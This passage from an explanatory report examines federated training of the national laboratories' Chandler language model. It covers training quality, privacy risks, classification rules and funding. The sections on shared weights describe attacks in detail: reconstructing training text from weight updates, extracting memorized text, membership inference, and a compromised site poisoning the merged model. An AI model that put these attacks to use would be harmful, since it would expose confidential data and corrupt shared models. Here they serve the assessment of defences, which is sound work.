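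Even these scores might show little benefit from merging. If the team split the papers at random, a model trained only on Sandia's third might do almost as well as the others on new papers. Questions about findings that appear only in Livermore's third would be a better test. The team could also give each site different subjects, such as physics to one and mathematics to another. This would better reflect the real differences between the laboratories, and the team could still do a monolithic run because the papers are public.

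According to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories have since deployed the workflow on classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data spread across the three sites. This makes NVIDIA's statement that the Chandler prototype ran on El Capitan more credible than Carlson's list of machines would suggest. But Kotevska and colleagues give no dates, so NVIDIA could be referring to later work. They also give no model sizes or scores for these runs, and outsiders cannot repeat the runs without access to the laboratories' classified systems.

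### Evidence on quality from other projects

The best evidence that federated training can match centralised training comes from Photon. Sani and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, using a server in England. For the largest, which had 7 billion weights, they used one client with eight H100s in each of Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra. They compared the models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. At sizes up to 7 billion weights, the federated models had lower perplexity than the centrally trained ones.

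Photon exchanged 64 to 512 times less data than ordinary distributed training, which combines results after every step. This suggests its copies trained for 64 to 512 steps between exchanges. The rough estimate of 350 steps for Chandler's copies falls within that range.

Part of Photon's advantage came from its training settings. Sani and colleagues combined small batches with very high learning rates, so each step changed the weights a lot. In centralised training, batches that small failed unless they lowered the learning rate. Averaging several copies of the model smooths out some of the random variation and allows the larger steps. A team that starts from an already trained Llama model probably can't use this approach, because large steps could erase much of the earlier training.

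Photon's time savings don't carry over to Chandler either. Sani and colleagues report that Photon took 35 per cent less time than standard distributed methods, largely because it communicated less. Chandler's monolithic runs took place inside one supercomputer, where communication is fast, so communicating less could save much less time.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested federated learning with many more clients. The Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems*, a one-page summary, describes fine-tuning runs with up to 96 clients on an exascale supercomputer, presumably Oak Ridge's Frontier. Exascale machines can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Accuracy stayed stable when clients had different data, when some dropped out, and when the researchers added noise to protect privacy. Communication and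 waiting limited the runs more than learning did, and communication overhead grew roughly in line with the number of clients and the size of the model.

With only three clients, Chandler avoids most of that growth, but its largest model makes every exchange resource-intensive. The summary gives no accuracy figures or model sizes, so it is hard to tell how demanding the tests were. All the clients also appear to have run on one machine, without the separate queues, firewalls and long-distance links that the weapons laboratories deal with.

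Li and colleagues' chemistry experiment is closer to the laboratories' situation, because each site had a different kind of data and the amounts were very uneven:

| Supercomputer | Type of question | Training examples | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Chemical reactions | 1,925,903 | 768 |
| Perlmutter | Converting names of molecules | 1,217,627 | 256 |
| Frontier | Describing molecules | 120,565 | 512 |
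| Polaris | Predicting properties | 78,319 | 252 |

The merged model's loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 4.0 to 1.4. Some of this may reflect the model learning the format of the answers, which are often short and follow fixed patterns. The merged model also had an advantage over the local copies, because the test covered all 14 chemistry tasks and each copy had just been training on two to six of them. Li and colleagues did not report how each copy did on its own tasks, which would be the more relevant comparison for a Sandia engineer with a question about Sandia's own components.

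Li and colleagues adjusted the number of training steps so that every site needed about 40 minutes per round, which may have hurt Polaris, the site with the least data. At its measured speed of roughly 250 examples a second, Polaris could go through its 78,319 examples seven times in a round. Aurora, with far more data and faster processors, could go through its own fewer than three times. Polaris's copy of the model had the highest loss on the full test. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, but the repetition could also have pulled the copy further from the merged model.

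The weapons laboratories face the same choice with their internal documents. If all three train for the same length of time in each round, no processors sit idle, but the laboratory with the smallest archive repeats its documents most often, so its copy of the model is more likely to drift and to memorize passages. If each laboratory makes the same number of passes through its documents, the ones with less text have to wait for the one with the most.

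## What shared weights can reveal about the data

Sandia Lab News reports that the three laboratories trained Chandler by sharing only its weights, "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves". It adds that research will continue so that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". Even though each laboratory keeps its own documents, sharing the weights also shares anything the model has memorized from them.

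Ordinary training can encourage memorization, because a model that can recite a document with certainty has the lowest possible loss on it. The weights are also large enough to hold the text. Sandia's 150 million tokens come to about 600 MB of plain text, while the 70-billion-weight Llama is 141 GB, more than 200 times as large. Even the smallest Llama, at about 2.5 GB, is four times the size of the text.

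The risk depends on what a person can see:

| Who | What they see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever does the averaging | Each laboratory's separate copy, every round | Reconstruction: working out the training text from the change in the weights |
| A user of the finished model | Its answers | Memorization: the model repeats training text |
| Someone who obtains the weights | The whole file | Recovery of text that ordinary questions don't bring out, and clues to what the archive contains |

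All of these people could also attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in the training data. This can matter even if no text leaks, because an outsider who confirmed that Livermore holds a report on a certain material would learn something about Livermore's work.

### What one laboratory's update gives away

The server has both the model it sent out and the copy that came back, so it can subtract one from the other. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the difference is the gradient multiplied by the step size. The gradient is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch, and the server can separate those contributions when there are few tokens.

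*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, by computing gradients on 16-token Wikipedia passages and trying to recover the text from the gradients alone. It also tested a common defence, adding random noise of increasing strength. The table shows how closely the recovered tokens matched the originals, where 100 is a perfect match.

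| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Larger batches and stronger noise both made text harder to recover, but an observer could still recover some at noise levels that hardly affected the model's learning. An earlier method had recovered nothing once any noise was added, so a defence that stops today's methods may fail against later ones. Rounding the numbers more coarsely did not prevent recovery either, so the message quantization that Chandler's team used to reduce traffic is not a privacy measure.

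Text is much harder to recover from Chandler's updates. The largest batch in the table has 128 tokens and one training step. With two epochs and eight rounds, each round on Sandia's internal documents would cover about 37.5 million tokens, nearly 300,000 times as many, over a long series of steps. None of these experiments comes close to reconstructing text from such an update. The attacks are improving, though, and *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier methods on long passages and large batches. Anyone who keeps a laboratory's copy can also try newer methods on it years later.

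Whoever runs the server can get at the text more easily by prompting the updates, since each is a complete language model just trained on one laboratory's documents. They can also compare the model's loss on a suspected document before and after the round. If the loss fell much more than it did on similar documents, the laboratory probably trained on that one. In the arrangement Carlson describes, the server is at Sandia, which could examine the other two laboratories' updates without their seeing Sandia's.

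### Text that a user can draw out

Researchers usually count a passage as memorized if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that precedes it in the training document.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) measured memorization under the kind of training Chandler had, continued pretraining of Llama models, but without federation. The researchers trained on groups of 200 long Wikipedia articles and checked whether each model could write an article's last 50 tokens. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples and asked them to produce 20 tokens. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, mixed real medical records into medical questions and counted near-exact copies of 50 tokens. The figures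 given here from this last study are from its tests with all the data in one place.

| Test | Model | Exposure | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Democratizing AI* | Llamas of 1 to 13 billion weights | 6 passes | Under 1% |
| *Democratizing AI* | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 pass | About 5% |
| *Democratizing AI* | Llama 3.1 70B | 6 passes | 67% |
| Slack and Al Moubayed | Llama 3 8B | Up to 8 passes | 18% |
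| Slack and Al Moubayed | Llama 3 70B | Up to 8 passes | 26% |
| Bossy and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | No duplicate records | 3% |
| Bossy and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | No duplicate records | 17% |

In all three, the 70-billion-weight models memorized more than the smaller ones. This is a concern for Chandler's team, whose largest base model is that size and whose training runs make two passes through the documents. In the Wikipedia test, a Llama with 405 billion weights memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-weight one, probably because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for its size. The Wikipedia result may overstate the risk, because the researchers used the articles in the last 50 training steps and tested the models immediately afterward. In a longer run, a model has more time to forget text from the early steps.

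The two results for 8-billion-weight models, under 1 per cent and 18 per cent, probably differ because 20 tokens are much easier to reproduce than 50, and because Slack and Al Moubayed used small sets of often formulaic text. In their experiments, medical phrases, questions and names were the most likely to be memorized, and news and reviews were among the least likely. Weapons reports, with their standard headings, part names and test procedures, are probably closer to the medical text. Some of what a model repeated from these reports would be harmless boilerplate.

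Slack and Al Moubayed also found that memorization rose steeply in the first few passes through the training data, often before the models performed best on new text. A team that stops training when quality peaks may therefore stop too late to prevent it.

### Why averaging does not remove memorized text

Bossy and colleagues also ran a federated version, the closest published parallel to Chandler on this question. Three clients, each with a different medical dataset, trained models of 1 to 7 billion weights over five rounds, with one epoch between exchanges. When the clients trained all the weights, as Chandler's team apparently does, the merged models still showed "alarmingly high rates of memorization". The rate rose with every round, and most models reached their highest accuracy in the last two rounds.

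Federated training reduced memorization in most of these tests compared with ordinary training, though not for Llama 2 7B. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with three clients and three rounds of federated averaging, then used plagiarism software to look for copied or paraphrased training text in its output. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced such text.

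| Task | Data in one place | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.56% | 0.43% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% |
| Answering questions | 2.15% | 2.92% |

A simplified calculation shows why averaging dilutes memorized text without removing it. Suppose only Livermore has a certain passage, its copy of the model counts for a third of the average, and one round of training takes that copy nine tenths of the way to memorizing the passage. The other two copies are not trained on it, so the merged model ends up 30 per cent of the way there. In the second round, Livermore trains on the passage again and closes nine tenths of the remaining gap, which brings the merged model to 51 per cent. With a thousand equal clients, the merged model would be at about 0.2 per cent after two rounds.

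If the passage is in all three archives, merging doesn't dilute its effect, because every laboratory's copy of the model moves in the same direction. After two epochs the merged model would be 99 per cent of the way to memorizing the passage. Real models don't learn in such regular steps, but the arithmetic shows why results from phones, where thousands of clients contribute, offer little reassurance when there are only three laboratories.

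Prompting the model with one laboratory's documents can also bring out another laboratory's text. In Udsa and colleagues' dialogue test, 1.45 per cent of prompts from one client's data produced text that matched another client's, almost the same as the 1.53 per cent that matched the client's own. For question answering, the figures were 0.81 and 1.45 per cent. The software also counts similar ideas as matches, so some of these may be coincidences. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) reports that a participant that followed the training rules could recover personal details from other clients' Chinese legal documents. The weapons laboratories share a technical vocabulary, so a Sandia engineer could unintentionally type something close to the opening of a Livermore report.

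FedProx, a remedy for client drift that holds each copy close to the shared model, made the problem worse. The question-answering rates rose from 1.45 to 3.68 per cent for a client's own text and from 0.81 to 2.15 per cent for other clients' text. The laboratories would need to check for this effect before adopting FedProx.

### What someone with the weights can learn

A person who has the model's weights can do everything a user can, without any filter on the answers or record of the questions. They can also train the model further and compare it with the original Llama, which anyone can download.

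Further training can bring back information that a model seems to have forgotten. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Enron's emails to teach six models of 0.1 to 4 billion weights to link people's names with their email addresses. Training on unrelated text then made the models worse at recalling the addresses. A short round of fine-tuning on examples the models had generated raised the recovery rate by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the rate rose from 42 to 63 per cent for a model that had seen the addresses but did not rise for a matched model that had not seen them, so better guessing alone does not explain the gain.

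Recovery was much weaker for random pairings, and after the researchers trained the model to forget the information. Email addresses often contain the person's name, which makes them easier to recover than arbitrary part numbers. Still, the result means a laboratory can't show that a model is safe just by asking it questions and getting no secrets back.

The weights can also show what kind of documents a model learned from. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used only the original and fine-tuned weights to choose public web pages that resembled the hidden training data. A news classifier trained on these pages reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen text and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of a model's training text came from each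 subject area. At best, the estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old models.

Neither method recovers the documents. But the mix of subjects in a weapons laboratory's archive could be sensitive, since it might show which components or materials the laboratory has focused on most.

### Removing duplicates and changing the training

Removing duplicates is the easiest defence. When Bossy and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B, the model memorized about 4 per cent of the records that appeared once and 62 per cent of those that appeared ten times. Each weapons laboratory can search its own archive for repeats. To find reports that more than one of them holds, the laboratories could compare digital fingerprints of the files, though a revised edition would have a different fingerprint. Removing every duplicate would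 still not be enough for the 70-billion-weight Llama, which memorized about 5 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in a single pass.

Some changes to the training itself reduce memorization further. Goldfish loss leaves a random share of the tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict them and tends to make mistakes when reciting a passage. In Bossy and colleagues' test, leaving out half the tokens cut memorization of the duplicated records from 62 to 3 per cent and lowered accuracy from 53.8 to 51.7 per cent. *Democratizing AI* reports that Goldfish loss also reduced exact copying by very large models to about the level of articles outside the training set. Slack and Al Moubayed instead penalised the model for assigning too high a probability to short phrases. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, this cut memorization from 26 to 7 per cent and lowered task performance by about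 5 per cent.

Another way to reduce memorization is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In Bossy and colleagues' federated tests, it cut memorization by up to a factor of ten and shrank the exchanged files 130-fold, with little loss of accuracy. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, however, memorization of unduplicated records fell only from 17 to 10 per cent. LoRA could also limit how much Chandler learns from the documents.

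### Hiding the separate copies

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the average without seeing any laboratory's copy. One version uses random numbers that cancel out. Let $w_S$, $w_A$ and $w_L$ be the weights from Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, each already multiplied by that laboratory's share. Each pair of laboratories agrees on a secret random number, $a$, $b$ or $c$, and the server receives only these three values:

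$$w_S + a - c, \qquad w_A + b - a, \qquad w_L + c - b$$

Each value looks random on its own, but their sum is exactly $w_S + w_A + w_L$.

Bossy and colleagues tested a three-client version that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. Averaging their 25 million LoRA weights took 11 seconds, and averaging 100 million numbers took 68 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the 8-billion-weight Llama would need an hour and a half per round and the 70-billion-weight one about 13 hours. Random masks need far less computing because they involve only addition.

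Secure aggregation hides less among three parties than among thousands, because everyone still receives the merged model. A laboratory can subtract its own contribution:

$$\frac{w - s\,w_k}{1 - s}$$

Here $w$ is the merged model, $w_k$ is the laboratory's own copy and $s$ is that copy's share of the average. The result is the average of everyone else's copies. That average would cover 999 copies in a system with a thousand equal clients, but it covers only two with three laboratories. If two laboratories pool their results, they can recover the third's copy exactly.

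The runs that Carlson timed apparently had two clients at Sandia and one at Livermore. Sandia could have subtracted its own two clients' weights from the combined weights and recovered Livermore's, with or without secure aggregation. This did no harm because the documents were public papers, but a run on internal documents would need each laboratory to control its own client.

Confidential computing protects the averaging by keeping the program and its data in encrypted memory that the server's administrator can't read. The server's processor also issues a signed statement of which program is running, which the other laboratories can check before they send their weights. They have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and they need hardware with this feature. Like secure aggregation, confidential computing doesn't protect text that the merged model has memorized.

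### Differential privacy

NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as the strongest known protection for what a trained model gives out. It is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

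$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can increase the probability of a result. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the record makes no difference. $\delta$ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and people usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain report was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, studying the model can raise their confidence to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$:

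| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in probability | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

A large $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees very little, although a model may leak much less in practice than the limit allows.

The usual method clips each record's gradient to a maximum size and then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but makes the model worse. Bossy and colleagues did not manage to apply the full method, partly because it required a simpler optimizer that trained their model poorly. Strong clipping alone cut memorization of duplicated records from 42 to 9 per cent without lowering accuracy, but it provides no guarantee. They also tried adding noise to a finished model. One level of noise reduced memorization from 30 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 55.3 to 54.1 per cent, but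 two and a half times as much noise reduced accuracy to 11 per cent.

A bigger difficulty for a weapons laboratory is that the guarantee covers individual records, but a secret is usually a fact that can appear in many records. If ten reports give the same dimension of a component, the limit for all ten together is $10\varepsilon$. Even with $\varepsilon = 1$, that allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

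The laboratories could instead treat each whole archive as one record, but the noise would have to be large enough to hide everything that one laboratory contributed. For the same guarantee, the noise in an average of three clients is more than 300 times as large as in an average of a thousand, so the merged model would probably learn almost nothing.

Differential privacy works best when the useful knowledge is spread across many documents and the sensitive details appear in only a few. It would let Chandler learn how engineers generally describe a type of failure, but not a finding that appears in a single report, even a useful one.

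### A bad contribution from one site

Weights can also carry problems into the merged model. Filmore warns in *Decentralized Defense* that a single compromised participant can poison a shared model, for example by teaching it false statements. She argues that federated learning helps detect such attacks. However, it also makes detection harder in one respect, because nobody can inspect all the training documents.

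Plain averaging does not protect against a participant that manipulates its weights. A laboratory with a third of the data can move any merged weight as far as it likes by moving its own copy three times as far. A dishonest participant can alter its weights so that the merged model leaks more of the other clients' text.

An accident is more likely than sabotage among these three laboratories. The team had trouble saving and converting the model, and a damaged file from one site would spoil the average for all three. The server can catch many such faults by checking each copy for impossible values and testing it on public text before averaging. These checks could miss a copy that behaves normally except on a few chosen questions. With secure aggregation, the server can't examine the separate copies, so the laboratories have to give up some protection against bad contributions to get more privacy.

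Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of extreme values. The table shows how it would treat the changes to two weights.

| Situation | Sandia | Los Alamos | Livermore | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's file is damaged | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5.00 | 1.68 | 0.03 |
| Only Livermore has documents on a subject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

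The median removes the damage, but it also removes knowledge found only in Livermore's documents. With three clients that hold different documents, the software can't distinguish an error from specialist knowledge. Krum, a robust rule, needs at least five clients to tolerate one faulty client. The three laboratories would do better to have people investigate an unusual copy before the server merges it.

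### Which defences Chandler used

NVFlare supports differential privacy and homomorphic encryption. The programme for NVIDIA's September 2025 conference also includes talks on combining NVFlare with secure aggregation and confidential computing. Swift, the bank messaging network, described a trial of several of these methods on artificial data. A Dutch company presented a system for genetic data that runs on H100s in confidential mode.

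Carlson and Siefert's abstract in the same programme mentions none of these defences. The four NVFlare features that Carlson credits in his slides all save memory or reduce traffic. The project's SSH tunnels protect the weights from eavesdroppers in transit, but the recipient can still examine them. No public source states which privacy defences, if any, the team used. The laboratories may rely mainly on controlling who can use the model and its weights, whatever the classification rules require.

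Other Department of Energy laboratories are working on the problem. *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI* describes two methods that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed with Argonne. One controls privacy across a federated system, and the other adds tracking tags, which could help to trace a leaked model but would not prevent the leak.

Because the arXiv papers are public, Chandler's team could use them to measure memorization safely and publish the results in full. The team could prompt the finished models with openings from each site's third of the papers, count how often the models continued them word for word, and compare the federated models with the monolithic ones. Carlson's slides don't include such a test.

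## Agreements, classification and funding

The model weights that the three laboratories exchange can contain text from the documents used to train them, so the laboratories had to decide before training began who could receive the weights. An agreement between the laboratories set some of the rules, and US secrecy law sets others.

### The memorandum of understanding

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding among the executives who run the ASC programme at each laboratory. Such a memorandum sets out how organisations will work together, usually without transferring money. Jen Gaudioso, who directs ASC at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that the agreement puts the laboratories' "data management and weight-transfer protocols" in one place. The article does not give the memorandum's date or quote its terms.

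Although the laboratories have the same owner, a different contractor runs each one and answers to NNSA for protecting what it holds, so they need an agreement to share a file. The laboratories have long had procedures for sending each other reports, which a trained reader can check first, but nobody can tell what a file of weights reveals by reading it. The memorandum presumably had to settle who may hold the separate copies, how long the server keeps them and who may use the merged model.

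The agreement probably had to cover data management even though the documents stay at each laboratory. If Los Alamos discovered after the fifth round that it had trained on a report it should have left out, the report would already have influenced the merged model at all three sites, and there would be no clean way to remove that influence. The laboratories would have to go back to the weights from before the report was first used, if anyone had saved them. Sandia and Livermore therefore depend on how carefully Los Alamos screens its documents.

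A single agreement also reduces the number of approvals needed. In an eight-round run with the server at Sandia, 32 of the 48 transfers pass between laboratories, and the run would stall if an official had to approve each one. Gaudioso called the memorandum the foundation for an "agile federated-learning ecosystem", which suggests the laboratories intend to use it for later models too.

Sandia Lab News describes the project as an extension of efforts such as the BANYAN Institute for Generative AI, through which the laboratories already share datasets, models and software. Chandler is for documents they can't share that way.

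### Restricted Data

The United States has two systems for classifying information. In the ordinary one, an official has to decide that something needs protection. The U.S. Code defines classified information for NNSA this way, as information that officials have determined needs protection under a series of executive orders and have designated accordingly.

Restricted Data needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies the category to all data on three subjects, except what the government has since declassified or removed from the category:

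- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

A weapon designer's new calculation is therefore Restricted Data as soon as the designer writes it down. People in the field call such information "born secret".

Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information decides whether a cleared reader needs it for official work. Two engineers at the same laboratory with the same clearance may therefore lack permission to read each other's reports.

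Information also stays classified when it is repeated in a new document. If an engineer paraphrases a secret report in an email, the email is secret too. At the Department of Energy, trained staff called derivative classifiers compare new documents with guides that list which facts are classified and at what level. They also have to consider compilation, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

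### What the rules imply for weights

The following points about model weights are inferred from these rules and are not official guidance. If a model trained on Restricted Data can reproduce even a few passages of it, the weights contain Restricted Data. A derivative classifier can't check 70 billion weights against a classification guide, and questioning the model may not reveal all the secrets it contains. The cautious course is to treat the weights as no less sensitive than the most sensitive training document. The laboratories would then have to keep them on computers approved for that level and limit access to the model to people with the matching clearance.

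This would limit the use of federated learning for classified documents, because sending the weights to another laboratory would transfer Restricted Data, just as sending the reports would.

It could still help with need-to-know. The owner of a report may be unable to justify giving it to hundreds of engineers at another laboratory, but officials might more readily accept that those engineers need a model trained on thousands of such reports. That distinction is reasonable only if the model can't reproduce much of any one report.

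A model trained only on unclassified reports from all three laboratories might still produce a classified answer by connecting facts that nobody had previously seen together, a problem known as compilation. To catch this, reviewers would have to check the merged model's output as well as its training documents.

### Has Chandler used classified documents?

The strongest statement that the project involved classified work is in NVIDIA's documentation, which describes Chandler as training across "three geographically distributed classified systems". The documentation also lists Carlson and Siefert's September 2025 talk as "Trilab federated LLM training across classified systems".

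A classified system is a computer approved for classified work, and it can also process public papers. NVIDIA's phrase closely resembles one in the Sandia Lab News article it cites, "three different, geographically distributed systems", which doesn't include the word "classified". NVIDIA worked with the team, so its writer may have added the word from knowledge of the project. The writer may instead have taken it from a loose reading of Hammond's remark about a future need to train on classified datasets.

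Carlson gives no classification for either dataset. One consists of public papers, and he describes the other only as "actual data from three labs". At least one of the machines in his timed runs, RZAdams, was unclassified. The "RZ" stands for Restricted Zone, Livermore's name for an unclassified network with limited access.

Sandia does not say whether Chandler's machines are on a classified network. Secrecy is probably not the reason, since Los Alamos says publicly that its Venado supercomputer is on one.

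Kotevska and colleagues reported that the laboratories had moved the work to classified machines by September 2026. The researchers did not say that the data was classified, but the laboratories would have had less reason to use those machines if it wasn't. The team most likely developed the method on public papers and unclassified machines before moving to classified documents. It is unclear whether the prototype announced in December 2025 came before or after that move.

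### What ASC spent

ASC paid for Chandler, but neither Sandia nor the Department of Energy has published the project's cost in its main accounts of the work. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which asks Congress for the programme's money, does not mention Chandler in its chapter on ASC. It does show how much the programme had to spend, in millions of dollars:

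| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | One-off money from a 2025 law | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Systems and Software Environment | 264.3 | 258.6 | 9.0 | 263.7 |
| Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security | 0 | 0 | 106.0 | 30.0 |
| All of ASC | 850.0 | 866.0 | 115.0 | 909.8 |

Most of the year-long work on Chandler fell in fiscal year 2025, when the AI subprogramme had no money of its own. ASC therefore probably paid for it from Computational Systems and Software Environment, which covered AI at the time. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts all AI work under Weapons Activities, which included many other projects, at $118.3 million in 2025 and $219.8 million in 2026.

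The newer subprogramme could plausibly fund Chandler's successors. The Department of Energy intends it to pay for secure AI infrastructure and for dedicated AI computers at the classification levels that NNSA's offices require. It also aims to speed up weapon design, manufacturing and certification, and to discover new materials. The 2027 request would fund a second year of pilot projects, and the department expects several of the resulting tools to enter early production use. It does not say whether federated training is one of the pilots. Sandia's AI for Nuclear Security team also took part in the May 2026 technology fair where Rajamanickam spoke about federated models, according to Sandia Lab News.

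### Request and enactment

The one-time funding comes from the July 2025 tax and spending law, widely known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Department of Energy calls it the Working Families Tax Cut Act.

Published figures for NNSA's AI money differ because some come from the earlier budget request. In its *National Nuclear Security Administration FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy assumed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would provide $146 million for AI in 2026 and $854 million in later years, or $1 billion in total. Congress provided $115 million. The money remains available until 30 September 2029, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. NNSA also gave the $115 million figure in an October 2025 press release, as reported by Salem (2025) in *NNSA partners with HPE and NVIDIA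 for two new supercomputers*.

The Department of Energy plans to build up a regular budget instead. It projects between $80 million and $83 million a year for AI for Nuclear Security from 2028 to 2031. With the 2027 request and the $106 million from the 2025 law, the total is about $462 million, less than half of the original plan.

Congress still has to approve most of this funding. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) states that by mid-July a House committee had approved a spending bill with 17 per cent less for NNSA than the agency had requested. The corresponding Senate committee had not yet reported a bill.

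### A legal limit on NNSA's AI spending

On 18 December 2025, the day Sandia announced Chandler, a new restriction on NNSA's AI spending became law (U.S. Code, 2025). From fiscal year 2026 onwards, NNSA may spend money on AI research, AI programmes and the computers for them only to support its own nuclear security missions (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*).

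Chandler fits within this limit because it is meant to help with nuclear weapons work. The limit would matter more if a laboratory wanted to use NNSA's money to build a general scientific model or to run an AI service for the rest of the government.

The law allows other parts of the Department of Energy, and other federal agencies, to set up lasting AI programmes for national security. An NNSA laboratory may support a programme for a customer outside the department if the customer pays the full cost, including utilities, and the work does not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission.

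### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The three laboratories also have a commercial language model on a classified network. In January 2025, Los Alamos announced that OpenAI's models would run on Venado, its NVIDIA supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company would install o1 or a related model with Microsoft's help, and that researchers from all three laboratories would share it. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Jason Pruet, who directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, as saying the models offered a chance to make contributions that had "seemed impossible just a few years ago".

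An OpenAI representative delivered the weights in person in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with an armed escort, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Keating reports that Venado moved to a secure network in August so that they could also use it for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 after a move to a classified network "earlier this year".

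Keating's April 2026 article describes the system as in use and demand as overwhelming from the start. Grider, a Los Alamos official, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

In this arrangement, the secrets in the weights belong to OpenAI. Using a model does not change its weights, so an engineer can have o3 summarise a classified report without the model memorising it, and the laboratories can control access to each report separately. They also got a stronger general model than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, about seven months after the announcement.

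The drawback is that o3 has no information from the laboratories' internal reports unless a user or a search system supplies it, so Carlson's objection to retrieval applies again. The laboratories also depend on a company for new versions, and each one has to be transferred into the classified network. With an open-weight model, they can keep the weights, and retrain or replace the model when they choose.

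The laboratories probably keep their documents apart, the obstacle Chandler's team set out to overcome, more because of need-to-know and ownership than because they lack a secure connection. Researchers from all three laboratories can already share one machine, Venado, on a classified network. Resolving need-to-know and ownership depends on agreements as much as on software.

The two approaches may eventually share hardware. Salem reports that Los Alamos has chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA to build two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission will run simulations that help NNSA do without nuclear tests, and Vision will use AI to speed up research.

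### Physics models under the Genesis Mission

Carlson reports in his August 2026 slides that the team is adapting the project's software to train "Foundation PDE models" of similar size as part of the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched this programme by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a platform that combines federal scientific datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers.

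PDE stands for partial differential equation, an equation that relates how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. The heat equation is a simple example:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha \nabla^2 T$$

The left side is how fast the temperature $T$ at a point is changing. On the right, $\nabla^2 T$ measures how the temperature there compares with that of its immediate surroundings, and $\alpha$ is how readily the material conducts heat relative to how much it can store. A point cooler than its surroundings warms up. Simulation codes solve equations like this by dividing an object into many small cells and calculating each cell's state at each of many short time steps.

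A foundation PDE model is trained on the results of many such simulations. Given the state of a system, it predicts a later state directly, much as a language model predicts the next token. This can be far faster than running the simulation code, but the predictions may be wrong under conditions unlike those in the training data.

The federated part of the software needs little change because averaging works the same way on any set of weights, but the training program has to be changed because Torchtitan and the Llama models work with text.

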